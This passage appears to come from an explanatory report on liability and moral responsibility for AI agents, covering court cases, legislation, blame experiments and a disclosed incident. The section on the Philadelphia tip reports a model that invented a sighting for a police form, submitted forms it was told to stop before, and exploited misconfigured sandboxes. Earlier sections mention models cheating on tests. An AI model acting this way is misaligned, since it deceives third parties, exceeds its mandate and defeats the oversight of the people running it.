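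- **Delegation.** It may pass some of the work to other people or programs, whom she hasn't chosen.

People manage these problems among themselves with incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt argues that all three might fail with AI agents. A bonus may not change how a program pursues its goal. Monitoring is difficult when an agent works very fast or takes unexpected steps. It is also unclear how anyone could fine a program or damage its professional reputation.

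He is right about programs, though the remedies don't all fail to the same degree. Software can keep a complete record of what it does, which few employees would tolerate, but the record can take a long time to check. If a rebooking takes 300 steps and the traveller spends ten seconds on each, she needs 50 minutes to check a job she could have done in 40. The rewards developers use in training work somewhat like incentives, but a model trained to pass tests may learn to cheat on them.

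Incentives and enforcement still work on the companies behind the program, which can lose money and customers. This supports Kolt's proposal to divide liability among those who design, operate and use AI agents. He also wants better ways to see what agents are doing, and he wants agents to take account of people other than their users. For example, an assistant might serve a traveller well by reserving ten refundable seats and cancelling nine at the last minute, but this might prevent nine other passengers from booking those seats.

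### One bad booking, four routes to liability

Suppose the traveller tells her assistant to get her to Madrid by two on Tuesday for no more than 300 euros. The assistant buys a non-refundable seat for 480 euros on a flight that lands at four. She needs to know whether the airline can keep the money and, if so, whether anyone has to compensate her.

If the law treated the assistant as the user's agent, the assistant would have had no actual authority to spend 480 euros, which was over her budget. But she gave it her card and her airline account, and the airline had no way to learn about the budget. A court might well find that the assistant had apparent authority, in which case the airline would keep the money. A human agent would then owe her compensation for disobeying her, but the assistant has no assets to pay it with.

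If the court found no apparent authority, the traveller would be free of the contract and the airline would have to seek a remedy from the agent instead. Kolt cites the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's objection that agency law stops being useful where AI systems are hardest to control, because it releases the principal from liability for unauthorised acts and presumes that the agent can be held liable for them.

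**The deployer as employer.** Several scholars have compared AI systems to employees. Under this comparison, the deployer, which is the company that runs the assistant for its customers, would be liable for the assistant's wrongful acts in the course of its work. Buying the wrong ticket is clearly part of that work. If the assistant had instead used the traveller's card to rent computing power for a project of its own, the company could argue that this was a "frolic", an act outside the course of its work. If that argument succeeded, the comparison would not make the company liable to her.

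Even for the ordinary mistake, a court would have to decide what counts as carelessness in a program, perhaps by comparing the program with a competent human travel agent. The traveller's claim could also fail if her contract excludes such losses, or because many courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial harm outside a contract.

**The developer as manufacturer.** Under product liability, the injured person doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless, but does have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. These rules mainly cover injury and damage to property, so they don't help someone who has only lost the price of a ticket. They would cover the traveller's injury if she had told the assistant about a severe nut allergy and it had ordered a meal that put her in hospital.

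One view treats the system as a **mere tool**, so she bought the seat herself. The airline keeps the money, and she can complain to the assistant's provider under her contract or consumer law. This is the simplest approach and the closest to current American law. It treats an assistant that obeys her the same as one that doesn't, unless the provider has promised that its tool will respect a budget.

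| Route | What the system counts as | Can the airline keep the 480 euros? | Who might compensate her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User as principal | Her representative | Probably | The assistant, which has no money |
| Deployer as employer | The company's worker | This route doesn't settle it | The company, if the mistake was wrongful |
| Developer as manufacturer | A product | This route doesn't settle it | Nobody, for lost money alone |
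| Mere tool | Her instrument | Yes | The provider, under contract or consumer law |

More than one route can apply to the same assistant. A court could treat it as the traveller's tool in her dealings with the airline, and as the provider's defective product if it injured her.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims case decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned bad advice from a company's chatbot. Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on the airline's website in November 2022, after the death of a grandmother, and read in its reply that passengers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Moffatt bought two flights for $794.98 and $845.38. The airline then refused the reduction because its policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow applications after travel.

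Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot "just a part of Air Canada's website". He found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care that its information was accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another.

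Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. He found the airline liable for its own negligence, so the decision isn't an example of an employer paying for an employee's mistake. It also doesn't depend on any definition of an agent, since a misleading web page would have led to the same result.

The Air Canada case is weaker evidence about AI than its fame suggests. Sookman relays a report that the chatbot didn't use AI. He also observes that Air Canada gave no evidence about how the system worked, when it might have tried to show that it had trained and tested the system carefully. A company that could produce better evidence or a disclaimer might do better.

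### California rules out one defence

California now bars the argument that Rivers rejected. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, added *section 1714.46* to the state's Civil Code, effective 1 January 2026. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm".

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) acknowledged that it had no example of this defence succeeding, though it mentioned *Moffatt* as an attempt. The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would also exclude evidence about whether the AI caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and whether others were at fault. The final text expressly allows all of that evidence.

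The law therefore removes a defense without making anyone newly liable. A person suing over the assistant's booking still has to prove every part of her claim. The provider can still argue that her instructions were unclear, or that nobody could have expected the mistake.

The foreseeability argument could partly revive the old defence, because the more freely a system chooses its steps, the harder they are to predict. A company whose coding agent deletes a customer's file would struggle to use this argument now, since this kind of failure is well known, but it would have a better chance with an entirely new kind of failure.

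The law doesn't use the word "agent". It defines AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input, for explicit or implicit objectives, how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. This is close to the textbook definitions. A chatbot with no tools falls within it, so its owner can't avoid the law by showing that the system was too simple to count as an agent.

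### Europe's product rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the European Union's 1985 product liability rules. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It applies to products that reach the market after that date. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists stand-alone software, software supplied as a service and AI systems among the products it covers. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. So does a company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains.

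Liability doesn't require fault. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court may presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence. This matters for AI agents because the company usually holds the records. Courts judging whether a product is defective must also consider any ability to keep learning after it reaches the market.

The directive covers injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial loss, so the traveller can't use it to recover her 480 euros. It might help a hobbyist whose coding agent wipes her family photographs, but not a programmer who loses a work file. For financial losses, contracts matter more. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear losses from an AI agent.

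The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI when someone was at fault, but it withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left and the case for trying again. Parliament is divided. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green member who objected to treating AI as a special case: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

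The comparison with a charger fits the directive well. The directive's rules apply to a product whether or not it can plan or follow instructions, so a court can apply them without deciding what an agent is.

### Whose access is it?

An assistant can also get its user into a dispute by doing exactly what she asked. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site. When the assistant kept shopping there, Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

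A district court sided with Amazon in March 2026 and ordered Perplexity to stop. It reasoned that the assistant had the customers' permission to enter their accounts but not Amazon's. On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) reversed the order. The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers when the assistant works:

1. The user asks the assistant to find something on Amazon.
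2. Her browser, running on her own computer, requests the page from Amazon.
3. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers.
4. The servers return instructions on what to do next, and the assistant carries them out in her browser.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges therefore concluded that the user enters Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. The assistant couldn't itself break the law because the law applies to "whoever" gains access, and the assistant is "a tool, not a person". The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers criminals for helping Perplexity get in.

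The court kept its decision narrow. It concerns a preliminary order on this set of facts and leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other ways. On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's request to reconsider (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). A software industry group had supported the request, complaining of "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026).

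The ruling helps Perplexity, but its effect on users is mixed. If the customer is the one who enters the site, she may also be the one who breaks its rules. The judges pointed out that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users.

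Wu objects that the result depends too much on where the software runs. Many agents run on the provider's computers instead of the customer's. If the traveller's assistant moved from her laptop to a data centre, the provider might become the one entering the airline's site, even though she gave the same instruction and received the same ticket.

Wu would ask whose purposes the agent was serving. A provider whose agent follows the user's directions would normally share her right to enter. The provider would lose that protection if it used the visit for its own purposes, like a servant who leaves his employer's business to pursue his own (a "frolic" in agency law). This approach treats the program as an instrument and the company behind it as the party that can hold or exceed delegated authority, which solves the problem of finding a legal person to fill the role.

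Wu's test is better than one based on a computer's location, but a single visit can serve two purposes. Suppose the assistant opens a page of fares to find the traveller a seat, and its provider keeps the prices for a database it sells. Her task required the visit but not the later use of the prices. A court would have to decide whether that use changes the character of the visit or is better left to contract and privacy law.

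### A right to delegate

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes a more direct solution, which is to give a customer a qualified right to let a program do whatever she may do in her own account. The right would have four limits. She could revoke the delegation at any time, the program would act under her identity, it could do only what she was already allowed to do, and the right would cover only her use of the account. The program would gain no claim of its own against the airline or shop. Such a program is an agent defined by its delegated tasks, and its mandate comes entirely from its user.

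Zhang and Xu compare three ways of deciding who controls such delegation. If the platform decides, it can protect its systems, but it can also exploit companies that have already invested. For example, a developer might spend 100,000 euros adapting an assistant to an airline's website, expecting to earn 150,000. Once the developer has spent the money, the airline can demand 140,000 for continued access. The developer would pay, because keeping 10,000 is better than earning nothing, but it would lose 90,000 euros overall. A developer that foresees this won't build the assistant.

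If the user decides, the airline can't make this demand. But the developer may then spend too little on safety, because some of the harm from a badly behaved assistant falls on the airline or other passengers.

They favour certification. The airline couldn't refuse an assistant just for being automated if it met standards for authorisation, record-keeping, security and the number of requests it makes, but could refuse one that didn't. In their simulations, certification wasted less value than leaving the decision entirely to either side, but they chose the numbers to illustrate the model, not to estimate any real market.

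They also accept that the best arrangement varies. User control makes more sense for comparing products than for a social network, where a program reading one person's messages also reads what her friends wrote. The proposal isn't law, and its effects would depend heavily on who set the standards. A large airline that helped write them could keep out small developers by making certification expensive.

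### When the delegate delegates

Suppose the traveller's assistant passes her request to a booking agent run by another company, and the booking agent buys the flight that lands at four. Under common law, an agent needs authority to appoint a subagent and remains responsible to the principal for the subagent's actions. Tomašev and colleagues want the same rules to apply to chains of AI agents. But if neither program is a legal person, only the companies behind them can owe the traveller anything.

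She probably has a contract with the assistant's provider but not with the booking company, so she would claim from the provider, which could then try to recover the money from the booking company. If the booking company had gone bankrupt, the provider would bear the loss. The "liability firebreaks" that Tomašev and colleagues propose would also work only if a company had agreed to honour any liability a program accepts.

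In California, the provider could argue that the booking company was partly at fault, because the law still allows evidence about "any other person or entity", but it couldn't avoid the claim by arguing that the booking program had acted autonomously. If a faulty component of the assistant injured the traveller in Europe, she could claim the full amount from either the component's maker or the assistant's manufacturer, and leave the two companies to divide it. For a lost fare, she would have to rely on contracts. Each company in the chain may have written its terms to pass the loss to its own customer, so the loss could fall on the traveller, who is the last customer.

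## Moral responsibility and whom people blame

A court can make a company pay for a defective product without finding that anyone deserves blame. Blame is harder to assign because most people think it is unfair to blame someone for something they could neither control nor foresee. When software chooses its own steps, what it does is hard to control and hard to foresee.

### The responsibility gap

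Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines able to learn would do harm for which nobody could justly answer. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it. She must know the relevant facts and be free to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so she answers for the results as long as it works as described. If it doesn't, the manufacturer answers.
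3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it runs, in response to surroundings that its maker never saw. Neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. So for some of its actions, nobody has enough control to be responsible.
5. People won't give such machines up, because simpler ones can't do the same work. These cases will therefore become more common.

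A candle illustrates the second step. If a man burns down his house while using a candle normally, he is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. For the third step, Matthias imagines a lift system that learns the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer built the system correctly, but a system that learns by trial and error is bound to make some errors. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a small child.

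Accidents that are nobody's fault are not new. Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth who steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, with a 20-minute delay on every signal. He thinks nobody is responsible in this case and society bears the loss. He worried that such cases would become routine.

The third step needs some updating for current AI agents, because a language model usually stops learning when its training ends. But Matthias also pointed out that people can only find out what a neural network has learned by testing it, and that a software agent may act where its maker can't see it. Both points apply to an agent that browses the web, so its behaviour is hard to predict even if its model never changes.

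### Answering for the decision to delegate

Matthias's argument requires foresight of a particular event, but we usually require much less before we blame someone. A man who lets an aggressive dog loose beside a playground doesn't know whether it will bite a child, or which one. He is to blame because he knew what kind of harm was likely and could have kept the dog on its lead.

The same reasoning applies to someone who delegates to a program. Suppose a company sends an agent to 100,000 web pages, and the agent has a one in 10,000 chance of doing something harmful on each page. Nobody can predict on which pages it will do harm, but the company should expect about ten harmful actions, and the chance of at least one is over 99.99%.

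Matthias dismissed statistics of this kind, arguing that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors. That is true, but people can be responsible for taking a risk even when they have no guarantee of how it will turn out. In a footnote, he conceded that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a risky type of lift if it didn't advertise the dangers properly. He called this a different point, but it covers most of the harm that people worry about.

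One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. If a clinic warns its patients about this and arranges second tests where it can, it has taken a reasonable risk, and nobody deserves blame when a healthy patient gets a false alarm. Someone still owes that patient an explanation, and someone should keep trying to reduce the errors. Neither duty depends on fault, so the patient can have someone to turn to even when nobody is to blame.

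### Does delegation move responsibility or add to it?

When an editor asks a reporter to check a date, we could think of the editor's responsibility as passing to the reporter. On that view, giving the job to a program would make the responsibility disappear, because the program can't bear it. Alternatively, we could think of the reporter as taking on a new responsibility while the editor keeps hers, which is to pick someone suitable and to answer to readers if the date is wrong. On this view, if she uses a program instead of a reporter, no one else becomes responsible, but she is no less responsible.

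The second account fits ordinary practice better, since a newspaper doesn't get out of a correction by naming the reporter.

The principal's responsibility depends on how much she left open. If she orders a particular action, she is responsible for it much as if she had done it herself, because she chose it. If she asks only for a result, she is responsible for wanting that result, for the limits she set and for her choice of delegate, while a human delegate is responsible for the means. When the delegate is a program, nobody who can be responsible chose the means. The responsibility gap that remains is much smaller than the one Matthias described, and it arises only in open delegation.

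Several people can share the remaining blame. The developer trained the program, another company may have connected it to a payment system, and the user gave it the task. Sharing blame doesn't have to reduce each person's part, since two people who push a car into a river together can each deserve as much blame as one would have deserved alone. In practice, finding out who did what is hard, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that it gets harder as systems become more complex.

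Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders deal with the gap by separating accountability from responsibility. They hold that a system can be accountable as the source of a harm without being responsible for it. The coding agent, for instance, was the source of the deletion, so it makes sense to correct it or switch it off, whatever we think about its mind. The distinction is useful to an engineer looking for the part of a system that needs fixing. However, "accountable" ordinarily means having to explain oneself to others or make amends, and switching off the coding agent achieves neither. If a company retrained the program and called that accountability, the programmer who lost a file would still need to know who would restore it.

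### Whom people blame in experiments

Public views about blame influence juries, voters and companies, even though most people have never heard of the responsibility gap. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with participants from Britain and the United States. Each participant read a story in which a person and an AI system both contributed to a theft from bank accounts. They then scored each party from 0 to 100 on how far it had caused the loss, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen the outcome.

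In the first study, 50 people read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. The second study, with 159 recruits, varied how much the user left open. The other three studies had 160 recruits each. In one of them, the AI gave the instruction and the person did the hacking. In another, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that made the plan and an "agentic tool" that carried it out.

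| Story | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to hack banks | 87 | 47 |
| User tells the AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI decides for itself to seek money, and chooses hacking | 49 | 73 |
| AI tells a person to hack banks | 87 | 57 |
| AI tells a person to make money, and the person chooses hacking | 94 | 26 |
| User tells a two-part AI to make money, and it chooses hacking | 28 | 70 for the model, 79 for the tool |

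Leaving the means open reduced the user's blame by 37 points. Leaving the goal open as well made almost no further difference, which is odd, because the user had then set neither the goal nor the means. Perhaps participants thought that anyone who uses such a system is partly to blame for what it does. Some may also have chosen the middle of the scale because they weren't sure.

Participants blamed people more than AI systems in the same role. A person who chose to hack banks received a blame rating of 94, while an AI that made the same choice received 74. The AI also received less blame than a person both when it gave the orders and when it followed them. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to disobey.

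The remaining study added the system's developer. In one version of the story, the developer had learned from its own tests that the system could attack banks, and released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the developer had skipped the tests. Participants considered the developer a major cause of the loss in both versions. Adding the developer hardly changed their ratings of the AI but lowered their ratings of the user, especially when the user had only asked for money.

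Describing the AI as two parts had a similar effect. Blame assigned to the user fell from 50 to 28, although the instruction was the same. Carro and Lagnado think participants spread responsibility over more parties. However, they compared new participants with those from the second study, who were about eight years younger on average, so the description may not account for the whole difference.

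All five studies used the same shocking, imaginary crime. Carro and Lagnado cite mixed results from other research. In studies of self-driving cars, people blamed the human less than the system, while in a study set on a farm, they blamed a robot less than a person or a company for the same decision. None of the five studies changed only the label by calling the same system an "agent" in one story and a "tool" in another, so they don't directly measure the word's effect on blame.

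### Vague goals and dishonesty

Letting an agent choose how to do a task may also change what people are willing to ask it to do. Köbis and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that people cheat more when they delegate to a machine, especially when they can give it a vague goal.

A vague goal might make cheating easier. Suppose an employee spent 40 euros on dinner and her employer will reimburse up to 60. If she fills in the form herself, she has to enter a false figure to get the extra 20 euros. If she gives an assistant exact instructions, she has to tell it to enter one. But if she tells it to "get back as much as you can", she can get the money without stating a false figure or even thinking of one.

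If Carro and Lagnado's results carry over to expenses, onlookers would also blame her less for the vague request than for the exact one. So the kind of instruction that makes cheating easier would also make it look more forgivable. These are separate findings, though, and they don't show that people choose vague goals to avoid blame.

This is awkward for the definition of agents by delegated tasks, which covers only systems that can work out some of the steps themselves. An honest traveller needs a system with that ability because she doesn't know which seats are free, but a dishonest employee can use the same ability to avoid knowing how she got her money.

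It is better to hold principals responsible for any means they could reasonably have expected, mentioned or not, than to ban open delegation. If the employee wouldn't be surprised to see 60 euros on the form, she deserves no credit for not having typed it. She could also have asked for as much as possible "at the prices on the receipts", which would still have left the assistant to work out which rules apply and how to fill in the form. The assistant's developer can help by having it show her each figure before it sends the claim, so that she has to approve or correct the false one.

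### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a real unsolved killing. Anthropic had given it the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of those pages, on the police department's website about unsolved murders, had a tip form. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page gave no description of the killer, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) notes.

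A filter marked the tip as spam, and no officer read it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, stopped the test that day, and told the police on 7 October. Two days later, the company disclosed it publicly in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with several other incidents that it said had minimal real-world impact.

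Nobody at Anthropic asked for a tip, but the company had delegated a very broad task. According to Bot Mutiny, the company's rules barred purchases, logins, new accounts, the entry of personal details and the submission of anything "destructive", but left the model free to submit forms.

**Delegated tasks.** Anthropic was the principal, and its delegation was almost completely open because the model had to choose both the task and the steps. For Falcone and Castelfranchi, a principal who delegates a result also delegates whatever action brings it about. By that standard, Anthropic delegated the act without knowing what it would be. On a page with a form, filling it in is a fairly literal way to perform an example task.

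It is less clear whether the act was within the mandate. A false lead in a murder case could waste detectives' time, so the ban on anything destructive might cover it, but a reader could also take the ban to cover only things like deleting data. Either way, Anthropic had no right to send the police false tips, so it couldn't have given the model permission to send them. The definition helps us identify who set the task and what the limits were, but it doesn't explain why the model made up a sighting.

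**Perceiving and acting.** Under the textbook definitions, the agent is the system that read the page and submitted the form. If its designers had followed Russell and Norvig's advice, they would have listed its environment and actuators, including something like "randomly chosen public websites" and "forms that don't require an account". That list should have concerned whoever approved the test. But these definitions don't cover permission, so they don't distinguish a false tip to the police from a harmless question to a museum.

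The goal "complete a plausible task on this page" predicts the made-up sighting quite well. A model trying to mislead the police would probably have described a suspect instead of referring to a description that didn't exist. Novaknown quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude appeared to be producing only "example content for the task", which fits the goal of completing a task. Researchers could test this by giving the model private copies of the website, some clearly labelled as practice pages, and checking whether the label changes its behaviour.

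Anthropic also attributed most of the incidents it disclosed to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. Persistence explains the Philadelphia tip poorly, because no rule prohibited Claude from submitting forms. Knowing which goal to attribute to Claude would help us predict similar incidents, but we would still have to determine who should have prevented this one.

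**Intentions and reasons.** If the model has beliefs and intentions, it may have lied, meaning that it said something it believed to be false in order to deceive someone. A model that thought the form was part of an exercise would be more like an actor who makes an emergency call on stage, not knowing that the telephone works. In Davidson's terms, it would have submitted the form intentionally but given the police false information unintentionally. If Hattiangadi is right that language models have no intentions, the tip was false but nobody lied. Anyone who thinks that only beings with intentions can deserve blame would then have to consider whether the people who designed and ran the test are to blame.

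**Grades of agency.** The automated test let the model submit the form without anyone's approval, and the tip went unnoticed for ten weeks. That is at least level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale. At level 5 the user only observes, but even she can stop the agent when she sees something wrong. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy score depends on how much the system affected the world, and in this case a spam filter largely determined that. A high autonomy grade would have been a reason to watch the test more closely, but it doesn't determine who was responsible for watching it.

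Anthropic couldn't have predicted this message on this page, as Matthias would argue, but it knew that the pages were random and that its rules allowed forms, so it could have foreseen that the model might send something false to someone who would take it seriously. It also had control. After finding the tip, it added a further check to its tests, and it later cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. Taking these steps afterwards doesn't prove that the company was careless before, but it does show that precautions were available, so there is little or no responsibility gap in this case.

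Some of the blame has nothing to do with AI. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". During the last nine days of that delay, people at Anthropic knew about the tip but the police did not. Anthropic says it told the police as soon as its technical review was complete. Whether that was soon enough depends on how the company should have acted, not on how an agent is defined.

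In a related test with clearer instructions, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms but stop before the final step. Several times Claude submitted them anyway, expecting another page asking for confirmation. This time the model plainly exceeded its mandate, apparently by mistake. But Anthropic had chosen to rely on an instruction when it could have blocked the final step or used a copy of the website.

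### Blaming the agent, blaming the user

Timaite and Castelle worry that companies will find it easier to avoid blame if people treat machines as actors. Air Canada's argument about its chatbot and the way people describe these incidents both give that worry some support. Novaknown's title emphasises what Claude was told not to do, although the instructions did not mention forms, and Anthropic's title refers to "unintended model actions".

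In the Philadelphia case, though, this language didn't spare the company from blame. The police said that "technology companies" must stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Anthropic reported that its instructions hadn't ruled out forms. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that, in some of its other tests, the company had misconfigured some sandboxes and its models had made use of the errors. Such descriptions attribute actions to the model while making the company's mistakes clear.

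Carro and Lagnado's results also suggest that the word "agent" does more to help users who give vague instructions avoid blame than it does to help developers. When the AI chose the crime, participants blamed the user much less, but they still considered the developer a major cause once they knew what the developer had done. A developer has more to gain from not being mentioned at all.

The opposite objection is that calling software a tool hides what it does unasked. If we hear that someone's tool sent a false tip, we naturally ask who used it to deceive the police, and in this case nobody did. An investigator who made the same assumption would waste time looking for a hoaxer. The word also makes a repeat seem less likely than it is, since a tool normally stays idle until somebody uses it. Novaknown reports that Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department,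 all incomplete.

Calling an AI a tool can also shift blame. Carro and Lagnado's participants rated the user's blame at 87 when the AI only followed orders, so a company that presents its travel assistant as a tool may lead people to blame the traveller for a ticket she told the assistant not to buy. A plain account of what happened would serve her better, including what she asked for, the limits she set, what the assistant did and what its developer had done to keep it within those limits. Once people have that account, it matters much less whether they call the assistant an agent or a tool.
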